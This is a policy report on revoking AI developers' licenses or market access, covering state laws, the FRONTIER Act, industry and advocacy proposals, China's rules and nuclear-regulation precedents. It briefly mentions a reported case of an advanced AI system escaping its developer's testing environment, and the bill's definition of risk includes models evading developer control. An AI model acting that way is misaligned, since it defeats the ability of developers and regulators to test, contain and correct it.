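# License revocation and loss of market access as sanctions on AI developers

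## What does it mean to revoke an AI developer's license or market access?

A government can revoke a company's license or end its market access in addition to fining it, or instead of a fine, which would leave the company running. Revocation permanently withdraws a license or other legal permission to operate. A company that loses market access can no longer legally sell to a country's customers or government, or buy inputs from suppliers there. Governments already hold such powers over banks, airlines and broadcasters, and since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have proposed extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

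Governments may be unwilling to impose a sanction large enough to end a firm. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he gave in 1989, the Australian legal scholar John Braithwaite described regulators whose only effective power is to withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that they can do it only after the most extraordinary offenses, so their implied demand to "cooperate or else" has little force. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) compares this with criminal trials. If the sentence for rape is death, juries that think death excessive will not convict. The book's remedy is a ladder of penalties, with persuasion and warning letters at the bottom and revocation at the top.

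A rarely used power may still have an effect. Among 96 Australian regulators that Braithwaite and others classified, one group had powers such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, but rarely used them. One agency in this group, the broadcasting tribunal, was known for "regulation by raised eyebrows". The data could not show whether these agencies got better results than the others.

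Governments have a further reason to be reluctant with AI, because several of them see their leading AI companies as national champions, firms whose success they treat as a national interest. A threat is credible if the party making it would still choose to carry it out once defied. Suppose a government warns its leading developer that it will close the company if it releases an untested model, and the company releases the model anyway. If the government then closed the company, it would lose jobs, tax revenue, a supplier to its own agencies and perhaps a lead over a rival country. If officials would rather settle, and the company can work that out beforehand, the threat isn't credible even if the law allows the closure.

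### What a license is, and how a firm can lose one

The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a license broadly, as any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or other form of permission. An AI law can therefore create a license without using the word. If a rule required developers to register with an agency before releasing a model, that registration would probably count as a license.

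An agency can act against a license holder in several ways short of revocation. Suspension withdraws the permission temporarily, usually until the holder meets stated conditions. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to discipline the holder and deter others. It suspends a certificate indefinitely to stop the holder from using it until the holder shows that it meets the standards. The FAA revokes a certificate when it considers the holder no longer qualified to have one.

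Refusing to renew a license can have the same result as revoking it, but it is less dramatic because the agency only declines to extend a permission that was due to end. US law limits this tactic. Under the same act's section on licenses, a firm that applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity keeps it until the agency decides, so officials cannot close a business by ignoring its application. Finally, a condition leaves the license in force but narrows what it allows. A regulator might let a developer keep selling its current model but forbid it to train a larger one.

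The effect of revocation depends on what the license covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, notes that a government could license either the activity or the entity. If each model has its own license, revocation removes one product and the company can keep selling its others, whereas revoking a single license that covers everything ends its AI business.

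### Four ways to take away a firm's business

A government can seriously harm a developer it has never licensed. Anderljung and colleagues note that regulators can deny market access even for activities that require no authorization. They give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies. An AI developer can lose four things, which different officials control.

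| What the developer loses | Who holds the power | How fast it bites | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | The agency that grants the permission, with appeal to the courts | Slowly after notice and hearings; at once under an emergency order | A suspension can end on compliance; after revocation the firm needs a new license |
| Government customers | Procurement officials and heads of departments | New contracts can stop at once; existing ones may run on for a time | Yes, by lifting the ban or letting it expire |
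| Private customers in one country | That country's regulators, ministers or legislature | Quickly for a service that runs on the developer's servers; hardly at all for copies that users already hold | Yes in law, though customers may have moved to a rival |
| Chips and cloud computing | Export-control authorities in the countries that supply them; in the US, the Commerce Department | Quickly for rented computing; over months or years for a firm that owns its chips | Yes, though the firm does not get back lost training time |

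How quickly a regulator can revoke a license depends on procedure. Before a US agency starts proceedings to withdraw a license, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The law makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. *Aviation Safety*, a 1998 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had used emergency orders to open only 3 percent of the 137,506 enforcement cases it closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. In ordinary cases, the holder could keep flying or repairing aircraft during the long proceedings. Most of the emergency orders went to pilots, and 77 percent of the emergency cases ended in suspension or revocation. Emergency powers evidently work, but grounding a pilot is a weak precedent for stopping a large company overnight.

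A government can also stop buying from a developer, which is a narrower sanction because the developer can still sell to everyone else. The US has two main ways to do this. Debarment formally bans a firm from receiving government contracts for a fixed period, based on a judgment about the firm. A supply chain risk designation allows the government to exclude a supplier's product after finding that it endangers government systems. The damage from either depends mostly on how much of the firm's revenue comes from the government and whether private buyers are also scared off.

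Each country controls access to the private customers in its own market. Even a country that supplies no chips can therefore use this power against a foreign developer, including when the developer's own government takes the developer's side. But a country can take away only the revenue that its own market provides, and a developer may prefer leaving a small market to changing its product.

Chips and cloud computing come earlier in the chain. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that many developers rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, describes a scheme in which Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. A regulator could then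 stop OpenAI by acting against Microsoft, though this would presumably disrupt Microsoft's other cloud customers.

Existing trade law provides other sanctions. The Entity List names foreign organizations that nobody may export controlled goods to without a license. A denial order goes further and bars a named firm from joining transactions that involve US-controlled goods. An export control directive is a Commerce Department order that requires a license before named goods or technology reach foreign persons. A directive covering chips cuts a foreign developer off from its inputs, while one covering an AI model cuts an American developer off from foreign customers, so the same legal power can belong in two rows of the table.

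### What the sanction is for

Governments punish companies for at least three reasons. They may want to deter violations by the firm or by others, to incapacitate a violator by removing its ability to cause further harm, or to show disapproval and so affirm that the rule matters. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the law needs incapacitating sanctions because some offenders do not respond rationally to penalties. They also think that bad publicity works less by frightening firms than by teaching them what counts as wrong. Financial supervisors in the US and the EU already publish the names of firms they punish, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could do the same.

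A sanction can serve one purpose, such as deterrence, and fail at another, such as incapacitation. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. If Meta had needed a license and a regulator had then revoked it, other developers might well have guarded their weights more closely, but the revocation would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it.

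### The licensing proposals of 2023

The proposals that brought AI licensing into mainstream US debate are no longer current, but most later argument uses their terms. On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. According to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Graham wanted an agency that issues a license "and can take it away", and asked whether the prospect of going out of business would be an incentive to behave. Altman agreed that this should "clearly" be among the agency's powers. He later told Senator John Kennedy that creating such an agency would be his first reform.

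Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and not for the models of the day. He said the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest dividing line, but he preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model could help create novel biological agents. Marcus favored a safety review like the one for new drugs, plus an agency with authority to recall products after release. Montgomery was doubtful. IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses, and she said only that "some" tools might "potentially" need a license.

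In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) put the proposal more loosely, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, with incentives for full compliance.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, from the same year, developed the idea further. It treats revocation as the most severe step in ordinary enforcement, reserved for particularly egregious cases. Its example is a company that repeatedly releases models that significantly aid cybercrime, causes billions of dollars in damage, and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator. It also proposes a license to release a model widely and perhaps another to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first.

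The paper says licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities and may be excessive for the systems of 2023. It also warns that regulators without enough expertise could fall under the industry's influence, and that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. The second warning matters for revocation because if licensing leaves only a few firms in the market, each becomes harder to shut down.

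Licensing had some momentum for a while, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included it for advanced models. But the industry's position changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he spoke of what America needed to keep winning and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He was presenting his firm as a national champion, and a government that accepts that argument will find it harder to threaten the firm with closure.

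### Why an international agreement would rely on domestic permissions

Several speakers at the 2023 hearing wanted global rules for AI. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that a US agency would have jurisdiction over US companies but not over AI from abroad. An international body would usually have even less power over a developer, because treaties bind the states that sign them, and those states control the licenses, customs posts and courts that can stop a company. The European Union is an exception, since its institutions can act on companies directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman named as a precedent, inspects nuclear material and reports violations to governments, but national regulators license power plants.

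An AI agreement would probably work similarly. Each government would write the agreed limits into its own law, for instance as conditions on a license to train large models. If a developer broke the limits, its home regulator could suspend or revoke its license. If that regulator did nothing, the other governments could close their markets to the developer or withhold chips.

Graham doubted that any of this would work without China. Altman answered that a world organization was unnecessary as long as some set of controls had global effect. He thought the United States could start such controls because of its power over the companies and the small number of suppliers in the chip industry. His argument depends on how long foreign developers continue to need those suppliers. It also leaves the U.S. government to act first against an American developer.

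## Which laws let a government stop an AI developer from operating?

No US law in force requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a frontier model, so the government has no general license to revoke. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI development, as the think tank American Action Forum notes in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Federal safety testing is voluntary. Five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 added a second voluntary scheme. A developer could presumably leave either scheme and keep selling its models.

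That same month, officials used an export control directive to restrict a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*, and wants Congress to pass a law written for the purpose.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress, developers and campaigners have proposed stronger ones. They differ in whether an order would stop the whole firm, a single model or a training run, and in how they treat models that a developer uses only internally, for example to write code or help build its next model. A ban on release would not stop internal use, and an unreleased model can still do damage. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced American system had just escaped its developer's testing environment (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte,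 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### What the state laws punish

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws require large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

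California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine them up to $3 million for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so private citizens cannot sue under it.

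Illinois is also the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, though this duty doesn't start until 2028. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). So the law covers internal models, but only by requiring developers to report on them.

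A fine of a few million dollars won't stop a frontier developer. More importantly, a developer can obey these laws without being especially careful. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a barebones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, and a larger fine wouldn't help, because a company that promises little and keeps its promise hasn't broken the law.

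New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a current filing with a state agency about their ownership and business. This is a form of registration, but the state does not decide whether a developer's models are safe enough to release.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It contained a "kill switch" provision on fully shutting down models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. The provision was among the bill's most controversial parts, and CSIS found nothing like it in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The laws that passed were modest and resemble what the industry already does, which probably helped them pass. But a law modeled on industry practice will seldom give a regulator grounds to close a leading company.

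### Fines and auditors in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the wide-ranging Great American AI Act. On July 23, they introduced a heavily revised version of its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925).

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of their compliance. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one.

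The Future of Privacy Forum thought the similar penalties in the June federal draft might be weaker than the state ones, because the state laws do not clearly cap the daily penalty for a continuing violation. The federal penalties could still be much higher for a developer that refuses to comply. A company that went 100 days without publishing its framework could owe $100 million.

The bill comes closest to licensing developers in its registration rules. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. This filing might well count as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no express power to reject or cancel a filing because the company's models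 are dangerous. The fine for operating without a current statement on file is $10,000 a day.

The smallest developer in the top tier takes in $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. The registration fine would be about 0.2 percent of that daily revenue, and a $1 million fine for a single violation would be about 22 percent. For a company ten times as large, the $1 million fine would be about 2 percent.

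The June draft also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court for an injunction, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The introduced bill keeps this route for the federal attorney general and for states that opt in. These passages provide for injunctions "ensuring compliance" and do not mention blocking deployment, but an injunction could have that effect. A court could presumably order an unregistered developer to stop running its models until it registered, or block a model's release until its developer published the required transparency report. In both cases the developer could end the ban by supplying the paperwork, even if the model was unsafe.

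The only license that the bill explicitly creates and lets officials revoke is for independent verification organizations, which audit AI developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers, and each very large developer would have to hire one. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risk. A verifier would lose its license if, for instance, it lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete. It could also lose the license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

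The bill is less clear about what happens to a developer that ignores the advice. Bullock criticized the June draft because a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then do nothing about the findings. The introduced bill only partly fixes this. It gives a developer 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do, but sets no specific fine for doing too little. Commerce must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but this instruction appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and may apply only to them.

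### Emergency orders against a model

The introduced bill has a stronger remedy for the most dangerous cases. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, and could also do so without a referral. The June draft would have sent such cases to the Attorney General, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

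The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something specific, such as giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

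The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional objections.

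A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Together, a provisional and a final order could stop a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

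A suspension order applies to particular models, so a developer could keep selling models that the order did not cover. But the order would normally extend to modified versions of the suspended model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by adjusting the model and renaming it. If most of a company's products ran on one model, suspending that model could be almost as damaging as closing the company.

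Breaking an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, about twice the daily revenue of the smallest top-tier developer. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison would probably deter executives who could treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

The Secretary would still decide whether to use the power. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. A verifier's referral would only require the Secretary to consider an order. Bullock noted in July 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

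The bill would also leave a gap in cases short of an emergency. Anderljung and colleagues reserved revocation for a kind of repeat offender that, under the bill, would face mounting fines and injunctions but keep the right to build new models unless one of them posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers regarding catastrophic risk. In its summary of the introduced bill, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the bill is meant to displace. The bill's wording also covers state requirements that developers obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection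 with releasing a model, so it would probably prevent a state from creating its own license.

### What Anthropic and ARI propose

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, which recommends that fines rise with repeated violations and with a developer's global annual revenue, though it gives no percentage. A fine tied to revenue would remain a deterrent as companies grew, unlike the fixed amounts in the FRONTIER Act.

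Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it presents the remedies as options for lawmakers. Under these options, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required safety reports, or if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or did not get enough time and access. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

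The agency could fine the developer for deploying models without adequate protection, and could forbid it to deploy any more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict access to models already in use. In one variant, the agency would have to sue for these remedies, and a court would decide whether to impose them.

The ban on further models has some advantages as a threat. The developer keeps its current customers and income, so no one loses a service they rely on. Its losses start small and grow as rivals release better models, and it can end the ban by complying. A government that would hesitate to close the firm might well carry out this threat. But if the dangerous model is already on sale, banning the next one does not remove it, and the agency would need the third remedy as well.

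It's unclear whether the ban would cover models that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic wants developers to report on the risks of such models, and parts of the framework refer to internal deployment, but the remedies refer to "deployment" without specifying whether that includes internal use. Anthropic would itself be subject to the rules it proposes. None of the remedies would permanently take away a company's right to operate.

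*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explicitly counts internal use as deployment. Under its proposal, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release, and could recall a model already in service. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act alone for up to 45 days. ARI's version would involve a judge much sooner, but officials would need most of their evidence ready before they acted.

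ARI would also have the government set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and test whether each developer met them. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. This would deal with the weakness Bullock saw in the June draft, because a developer could not simply note the criticism and carry on.

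### Blocking a release or a training run

In September 2026 three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters and noted that the senators had published no text. The power to block releases would apply to the model, and without a text it is unclear whether the duty of care or any other part of the bill would cover internal use.

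By the time a model is ready for release, the developer has spent the money and has a finished product waiting for customers, so a government that can act only then is under the most pressure to approve it. An official who stops a training run before it starts gives up much less, but has less evidence about what the model could do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that government be able to intervene earlier by blocking risky training. This goes beyond the remedies in his company's June framework. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would directly limit internal use. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, but opposed a general pause.

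Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to a November 2026 report in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban depends on what a system can do, so even a developer with an excellent safety record could not get permission to build a prohibited one. The pause would cover development itself, so it would also apply to models that a company keeps internal.

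In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a full licensing system, closer to the proposals of 2023. An independent commission would issue three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a license for the stated purpose. Cloud providers and data centers would need a compute license if they could perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

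The compute threshold is low enough that the rule would cover many data centers that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. A data center exactly at the limit would have to run continuously for about three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule would give the regulator a wide view of who was using large amounts of computing, and would let the regulator act against a developer through the company that rented it chips, as in the scheme Smith described.

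ControlAI's proposed licensing system would apply before a model existed, and so before anyone could use it internally. Applicants for a training license would have to submit plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting down an AI system. A separate board could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. ControlAI does not mention revocation, so it is unclear whether a developer that broke the rules on one model would lose its permission to train others. Lawmakers would have to settle that before anyone could compare the threat of losing a license with closing a bank or grounding an airline.

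### Registration in China

China already requires something close to a license, but only for services open to the public. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include most public chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover training runs or models that a company uses only internally.

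If a provider breaks the measures and no other law sets a penalty, the regulator can issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly and order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also govern these filings, let the regulator cancel a filing obtained with false information. The regulator also cancels a provider's filing after authorities close its website or revoke its business license for serious violations, but this adds little because the provider has already lost its business.

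A provider that lost its registration could no longer lawfully offer the Chinese public a service that requires registration, though the registration rules would not stop it from training models or selling abroad. The regulator can have other bodies block access to services based outside China. The sanction is therefore a loss of market access, as under the EU AI Act, which lets European authorities restrict or withdraw a model in their own market.

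### The laws and proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Strongest sanction | What it targets | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | The firm | Only through its safety framework and reports |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Fine of up to $3 million for later violations | The firm | Only through its safety framework and reports |
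| Illinois SB 315 (enacted; takes effect January 2027) | Fine of up to $3 million for later violations | The firm | Only through its safety framework, reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Emergency suspension, renewable every 90 days | The model, including its development; fines target the firm | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Ban on deploying further models; limits on existing ones in extreme cases | The firm's future models, then its current ones | Reporting yes; ban unclear |
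| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | Emergency halt or recall, which a court can extend | The model and its development | Yes |
| Senate draft (no text as of mid-September 2026) | Block on release | The model | Unknown |
| Amodei's plan (proposal) | Block on risky training | The training run | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Ban on systems with listed traits; pause in development | The model and its development | Yes |
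| ControlAI's licenses (proposal) | Refusal of a license; shutdown order | The training run, the data center and the application | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Suspension of the service; loss of registration | The public service | No |

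## Have nuclear regulators revoked the licenses of large operators?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and many other uses of radioactive material, has revoked the licenses of small companies but apparently never that of a working power reactor for safety violations. It has, however, kept large plants shut for two years at a time, which cost their owners far more than any fine. Japan has also let its largest nuclear operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), stay licensed, even after the Fukushima disaster. When Senator Graham compared AI with nuclear power, he assumed that a nuclear regulator will revoke a license when it has to.

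### What the NRC can do to a license holder

The NRC's powers resemble the ladder of penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The lowest rung is a notice of violation, which identifies the rule the license holder broke. Civil penalties (fines) come next, followed by orders to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The NRC can also demand information and bar individuals from the industry.

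The NRC grades violations from level IV, the least serious, to level I, the most serious. Violations at levels I to III go through an "escalated" process that can end in a fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). For working reactors, the NRC also gives inspection findings a color, from green to red.

The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day (NRC, 2026), but most violators pay nothing. Under the NRC's 2020 enforcement policy, a company with a clean recent record that unintentionally commits a level III violation will normally get a notice and no fine if it fixes the problem quickly and thoroughly. A company that neither found the problem itself nor fixed it properly may have to pay double the base amount.

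In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated actions, and 56 of them ended in a notice without a fine. The fines it proposed totaled $203,400, less than the maximum for a single violation lasting one day, and none were against a reactor owner. Fines therefore do little to threaten reactor owners. The NRC may be right that the large share of notices without fines is a good sign, because it suggests that companies are finding and correcting their own violations.

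The legal grounds for revocation are broad. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC the power to revoke licenses, and 10 CFR 50.100, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*, applies it to reactors. The NRC can revoke a license over a material false statement in the application, or if it discovers something that would have justified refusing the license. It can also do so for any violation of the act, the regulations, the license or an NRC order, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. A lack of legal grounds evidently does not explain why large operators have kept their licenses.

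The NRC can also issue an order that takes effect immediately if a violation is willful or public safety requires it, and the license holder has to contest the order afterwards. The NRC's rule for nuclear materials, in FindLaw's *Modification and revocation of licenses*, makes the same exceptions to advance notice as the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Small firms lose their licenses

Many of the firms that have lost NRC licenses do industrial radiography, which uses radioactive sources to check welds and metal parts for hidden flaws. The NRC revoked the license of a Kansas City firm in 2005 (NRC, *KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License*). In 2010 it revoked the license of a company in Molt, Montana, with immediate effect (NRC, *In the Matter of Mattingly Testing Services, Inc*). APINDE, a West Virginia firm, lost its license after it submitted an inaccurate training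 certificate and was found to have no qualified radiation safety officer, according to TMIA's *NRC Revokes License of West Virginia Company*.

The NRC can revoke a license even over an unpaid bill, and it has a standard form for doing so. In 1996 it revoked a license after the holder missed an installment payment, though this holder had also deliberately misused its material.

State regulators, who license many of the smaller users, have been more patient. *Revoked* (Reindl 2025) describes a small Wisconsin business that kept a handheld X-ray analyzer at a private home. In 2011 inspectors found that it had done no annual audits or hazardous-materials training and had ignored the state's letters. Six years later they found the same failings, and the state eventually revoked the license. The business's closure presumably harmed few people besides the owner, since customers could hire another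 firm.

The closest case to a license revocation for a large operator is Indian Point 1, a reactor north of New York City. Its owner, Consolidated Edison, shut it down on October 31, 1974, because its emergency cooling system did not meet federal requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to revoke the license (*Petition for Decommissioning of Indian Point Unit 1*, 1979). In February 1980 the NRC ordered the company to show why the license should not be revoked. The company consented, and that June the NRC revoked its authority to operate the reactor, which had produced no electricity for more than five years (Taylor, *Approval of Decommissioning Plan and Amendment of License for Indian Point*, 1996).

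The same petition asked the NRC to shut Indian Point 2 and 3, which were running, but the agency refused, according to the NRC's *Rescission of Order*. Those reactors would have been much harder to do without. GAO's *Economic Impact of Closing the Indian Point Nuclear Facility* (1980) found that Indian Point supplied nearly a third of the electricity in Consolidated Edison's area, at about a quarter of the cost of power from oil. The NRC may have had good safety reasons for refusing, but it took away only a permission that the owner had stopped using.

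### Peach Bottom and its sleeping operators

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to its *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refueling. In the order, the NRC called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety", as the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes it in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

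The NRC had tried milder measures for years. Between 1970 and 1987 it sent the plant eight notices of violation, and the company paid $485,000 in penalties, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*. Yet three of the four people running the control room were asleep at the same time on at least two occasions, and other operators played video games.

The company had to satisfy the NRC about its management as well as its operators before it could restart the plant. In October 1987 the agency put off reviewing a reorganization plan because the plan did not address corporate-level weaknesses. The company announced a corporate reorganization the next day, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. By then it was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity.

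In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest until then. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, its first against individual operators, and told the company that all levels of plant management "either knew or should have known" about the sleeping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. In March 1989 the agency amended the licenses to limit operators' working hours, and in April the commissioners voted to let the plant restart, about two years after the shutdown order.

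The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That is about 200 times the fine. The NRC never revoked a license, but its order imposed a severe financial penalty, and the NRC could lift it once the company changed.

### Davis-Besse

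In February 2002 FirstEnergy shut its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for routine maintenance. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that inspectors then found leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through the six-inch steel cap on the reactor vessel. The vessel is one of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. According to the NRC, FirstEnergy promised to keep the reactor shut until it had replaced the cap and improved its safety culture. The agency enforced this promise with a letter restricting restart.

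The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004 (NRC, *EA-03-214*, 2004). FirstEnergy had overhauled the plant's management and spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement power. The NRC also required annual independent inspections for five years.

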